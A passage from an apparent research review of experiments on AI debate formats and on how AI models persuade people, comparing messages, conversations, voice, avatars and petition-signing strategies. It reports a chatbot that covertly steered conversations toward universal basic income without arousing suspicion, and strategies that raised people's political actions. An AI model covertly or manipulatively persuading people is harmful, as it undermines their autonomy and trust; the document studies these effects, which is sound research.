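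Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weakened. The judge stayed more reliable, and the solver was almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply did not help. The story experiments may have had different results because the task was different. A weak judge can use a reply that points to a specific line of mathematics, but a judge who has never seen the story cannot settle a dispute about its meaning.

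### Required forms, assigned sides and speaking order

Debate rules can also set the form of a speech. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions in three rounds. In the opening speech, each debater had to state its claims separately, support each with evidence or a principle, and explain how the support connected to the claim. In the rebuttal, it had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it, and in the final speech it had to compare the two cases. The last two rules keep a debater from ignoring its opponent or attacking a claim the opponent never made.

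All the debates followed this form, so the experiment can't show what the form contributed. It measured the debaters' confidence, and the motions had no correct answers to check a verdict against. The debaters' average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with an estimate of at least 75%. Having to quote an objection evidently did not make the models take it seriously, though it might help a judge follow the argument.

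Kenton and colleagues varied the required format, but without an opponent. They asked the solver to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. If so, a format meant to help the judge check an argument may also make the argument harder to produce.

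Assigning sides can also force a debater to argue against its own view. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. The models then argued both sides under the same word limit, in three turns of about 200 words. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sided with models more often when they argued for their stated views. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

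The first result suggests that models argue less convincingly for positions they reject, which seems encouraging for debate. But the questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether this advantage leads judges to the truth. The judge may also have shared the debaters' views. Its own opinion probably decided many debates, since on average it chose the same side of a question in about 85% of the debates on it, whichever models were arguing.

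The same experiment compared debates in which both models wrote at the same time with debates in which the second speaker could read and answer the first speaker's argument within each round. When the models took turns, the judge favored the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. An equal word limit does not remove that advantage. In the mathematics training, the critic had the last word unless the solver could reply, which may have helped the critic dominate almost completely in the runs without a limit.

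## Whether form and medium matter when the content stays the same

The second speaker's advantage in debate suggests that the arrangement of an exchange can matter even when both sides have equal space. A lone persuader can also choose whether to present arguments in one message or in a conversation, and whether to deliver them in writing, by phone or through a face on a screen. If persuasion depends mostly on the arguments, banning chatbots or synthetic voices would reduce it very little.

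### A single message against a conversation

Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about the effect of conversation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid.

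Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from conversation. They ran two experiments in the US in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting opinion in one of four forms:

| Form | Did GPT-4 know the person's background? | Instructions |
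|---|---|---|
| Generic message | No | Write one message with the most persuasive case |
| Tailored message | Yes | Write one message adapted to the person |
| Direct conversation | Yes | Argue for six turns, using a range of tactics |
| Motivational interview | Yes | Ask questions for six turns so that people persuade themselves, and add no new arguments |

Each form had about 310 participants per experiment. A control group of about 620 read a message about board games or chatted about them.

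Most of the forms moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview, which the researchers had predicted would work best, was often the weakest and had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration. In the schools experiment, conversation with the model, unlike the messages, also made people more willing to see their opponents as reasonable, perhaps because the model often argued for tolerance on that topic.

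To check whether the content stayed the same, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of every text in one sentence. The summaries overlapped strongly across the four forms. This is good evidence that people saw the same main arguments, but a conversation could contain twice as many supporting facts as a message and still have the same one-sentence summary.

### Whether information explains the disagreement

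The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. In the 2025 experiments, conversation added 41% to 52% to the effect of a message. The same proportional increase would add only 1.2 to 1.6 points to an effect of 3 points, and Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed that. If conversation instead adds a fixed 3 points, they should have found it. Neither team's data show whether the increase is proportional or fixed.

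A difference in information could also explain the results. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.30 points per claim, so gains of 2.94 and 3.60 points correspond to about 10 and 12 extra claims. Their conversations may not have added that many. The slowed-down AI in the 2026 experiments made about one claim per 30 words, so a 200-word message might contain 7. Judging by the counts for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, a conversation contained roughly 12 on average across the eight instructions, or about 5 more than the message.

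By this estimate, a conversation added about 5 claims, worth 1.5 points, or half of the gain or slightly less. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different models and experiments. If the first few claims have more effect than later ones, as the 2026 results suggest, information would explain a larger share. The rest of the gain might come from answering objections or holding people's attention.

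The conversations in the study by Argyle and colleagues probably added less information. They lasted a few minutes at most, and the model was instructed to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, with no special emphasis on facts. At 0.30 points per claim, a 1.5-point difference corresponds to 5 claims, so a conversation with only two or three more claims than the message would have looked no better. The weak result for the motivational interview fits this account, since the interview kept the back-and-forth but left out new arguments.

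The number of turns doesn't seem to explain why conversation is persuasive. The AI limited to human length and speed was less persuasive than the unlimited one, although their conversations had nearly the same number of turns. It was only as persuasive as the debaters, although its conversations had more turns than theirs (6.4 against 4.7). The amount of information is therefore the best single explanation of the disagreement, but neither team held the number of claims constant. To do that, Hackenburg and colleagues would have needed to compare their conversations with a message that was just as long and contained as many facts.

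Outside an experiment, conversation has the practical disadvantage that the other person has to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot that argued about universal basic income only when it could do so without arousing suspicion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. The content differed as well as the form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form, but a message that people read may well change opinions more than a chatbot that has to wait for a chance to raise the subject.

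### Comparing designs across studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. Each estimate compares a model with human persuaders. On average the two were about equally persuasive, differing by 0.02 standard deviations.

Compared with people, the models did slightly worse in studies with one message than in studies with interaction. The difference was 0.048 standard deviations and was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.20 to 0.10). After adjustment for the model and the subject, it grew to 0.494 and became significant.

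The adjusted figure deserves little weight. All the Claude estimates come from conversations, and all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 estimates come from single messages. GPT-4 appears in both designs, but its conversations were about politics and its messages were about health. The analysis can therefore barely separate the effect of the design from the effects of the model and the subject. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their analysis may fit noise, because it estimates six numbers from 12 data points.

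The pooled estimates measure how much more or less persuasive a model is than a person using the same form, so even a reliable gap between the estimates for different forms would not measure how much form itself changes persuasiveness. If conversation made people and models more persuasive by the same amount, the gap would be zero.

### Style at a similar length

Wording is also part of form. Marusich and colleagues gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about students' grades or adults' incomes, and asked them to make their own judgment. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length.

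People's accuracy did not differ detectably between the four versions (p = 0.44), but they followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. With 80 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences between styles. The results suggest that whether the AI gives an explanation may matter more than how forcefully the explanation is written.

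### When the goal is an action

Most of the experiments on people measured their beliefs, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured their actions. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults chatted with models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. The control group chatted about a neutral subject, while the model tried to get everyone else to sign a real petition, for example on child poverty or facial recognition. To count as a signer, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

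The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organization 8 pence more of their bonus and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to let it keep the funds they had raised instead of switching them to another charity.

The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there are so few data points. The standard 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

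Better evidence comes from the information prompt. In the first experiment, it increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points). In the second, information about the issue again ranked among the best strategies for attitudes and came last for signing:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (points) |
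|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

Information had a large effect, at 16.2 points, but giving people more facts did not produce more signatures than the alternatives. In both experiments, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

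One reason may be that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. Someone who already agrees needs a reason to act now, which another statistic may not provide.

### What this means for a length limit

Hackenburg and colleagues did not limit message length in the petition experiments, so any conclusion about how limits affect signing is an inference. In the 2026 experiments on opinions, the limit on length and speed cut the number of claims by two thirds and the persuasive effect by about 30%. If claims do little to get people to sign, the same limit should reduce persuasion less when the goal is a signature. Fifty words may be enough to ask a supporter when they will sign.

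Limits on the number of turns could have the opposite pattern. Forming a plan requires the person to say when and how they will act, and a series of growing commitments requires several replies. A single long message has room for facts but can't obtain those answers. Allowing one message of any length might therefore restrain a persuader seeking signatures more than allowing ten short ones, and the reverse could be true for a persuader trying to change opinions. In the donation experiment with professional canvassers, the AI's lead was largest on helping people form a plan, which is consistent with this.

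The petition results may not apply to bigger decisions. Signing a petition is free and takes a minute, whereas someone deciding on a vaccination or a large donation may want much more information first. Every group in the petition experiments also had a text conversation, so the results can't show how well a single message would have worked.

### Voice, video and text

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) comes closest to changing the medium while keeping the content fixed. The study randomly assigned 576 people in the US to six groups of about 95. Five groups talked to an AI about sustainable shopping for at least five minutes, and the sixth had no conversation. One AI was a text chatbot with an ordinary, unnamed character. Another had a similar character and parallel instructions but spoke aloud through an animated woman. The other three avatars were a beluga whale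 and likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson. All five AIs had the same list of facts.

Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four pairs, one of which had less packaging. They also answered questions about their attitudes to the environment:

| Group | Change in low-packaging choices (out of 4) | Change in attitudes (scale of 1 to 7) |
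|---|---|---|
| Ordinary avatar, spoken | +0.94 | +0.29 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | +0.20 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | +0.27 |
| Beluga whale, spoken | +1.00 | +0.61 |

After adjustment for starting scores and personal characteristics, the ordinary avatar led people to make 0.40 more low-packaging choices than the chatbot did (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one extra choice for every two or three people. It had no clear advantage on attitudes (0.11 points, interval −0.08 to 0.29). None of the AIs increased the amount people were willing to donate to a climate cause.

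The result is evidence that the medium can affect a simple choice, but it doesn't show which part of the medium was responsible, because the avatar added a face and a voice and participants spoke instead of typing. The choices were also hypothetical. The chatbot did no better than no conversation at all, which is unusual in this field and may be due to its instructions. The AIs could volunteer one comparison of packaging and gave other figures only if asked, so they made little use of the information that seems to make chatbots persuasive.

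That rule also means the content may have differed. Each AI had the same facts available, but someone who asked more questions would have heard more of them, and people may ask more when they can speak.

The character can matter even when the medium stays the same. A whale character that described the Arctic as its home changed attitudes by 0.31 points more than the ordinary avatar did, although both spoke and had the same facts. When 287 participants returned about two months later, the ordinary avatar's lead over the group with no conversation was 0.26 choices, too small to distinguish from zero with that many participants.

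Other studies compare AI voices with something other than AI text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests with more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Recorded clips of the AI's voice were 78% as persuasive as clips recorded by people, and spoken conversations with the AI were 65% as persuasive as conversations with people. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, but it tested text by a different method, against professionally written articles, so the ratings don't show whether text persuades better. GPT-4o is also well behind current models.

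Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* describes a larger experiment in which AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their minds on a political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, and the researchers randomly assigned each one a male or female voice. On average, the voice made no difference to persuasion. Female voices did worse when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes, but male voices did not. The experiment compared only voices, so it can't show whether a phone call persuades better than a text message.

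No well-powered randomized trial appears to have compared an AI persuader's voice with the same persuader's text. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 700 people in each group, by the formula used above for truth constraints. Such a trial is practical, since *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by voice or by text, though to study their well-being rather than persuasion. The nearest evidence on video comes from the animated avatars, but it can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the sound.

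### How speaking changes what people say

Holding content constant across media is difficult because people talk differently from how they type. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analyzed 957 debates between 203 business students and an AI that took the opposite side on a strategic question, such as what Netflix should prioritize. Students used about 263 more words in the 458 spoken debates than in the typed ones, compared with an overall average of 375. They also repeated themselves more when speaking but covered a wider range of ideas.

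Most of the wider range in spoken debates came from students saying more. Adjusting for word count reduced the gap in range from 1.40 to 0.18. Jain and Wang compared each student's spoken debates with their typed ones, which removes stable differences between people. But students chose the medium for each debate, and someone with more to say on a given day may have preferred to talk. The analysis covers only the students' words and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

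A more talkative receiver could help a persuader by revealing more objections to answer, but it also leaves the persuader less time to speak. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the 1,900 words that the unlimited AI wrote per conversation in 2026 would take nearly 13 minutes to say, and those conversations typically lasted 14 minutes in total. Speech therefore limits how much an AI can say even if nobody imposes a limit. If the number of claims matters as much as the text experiments suggest, voice would have to be more persuasive per word to match text over the same period.
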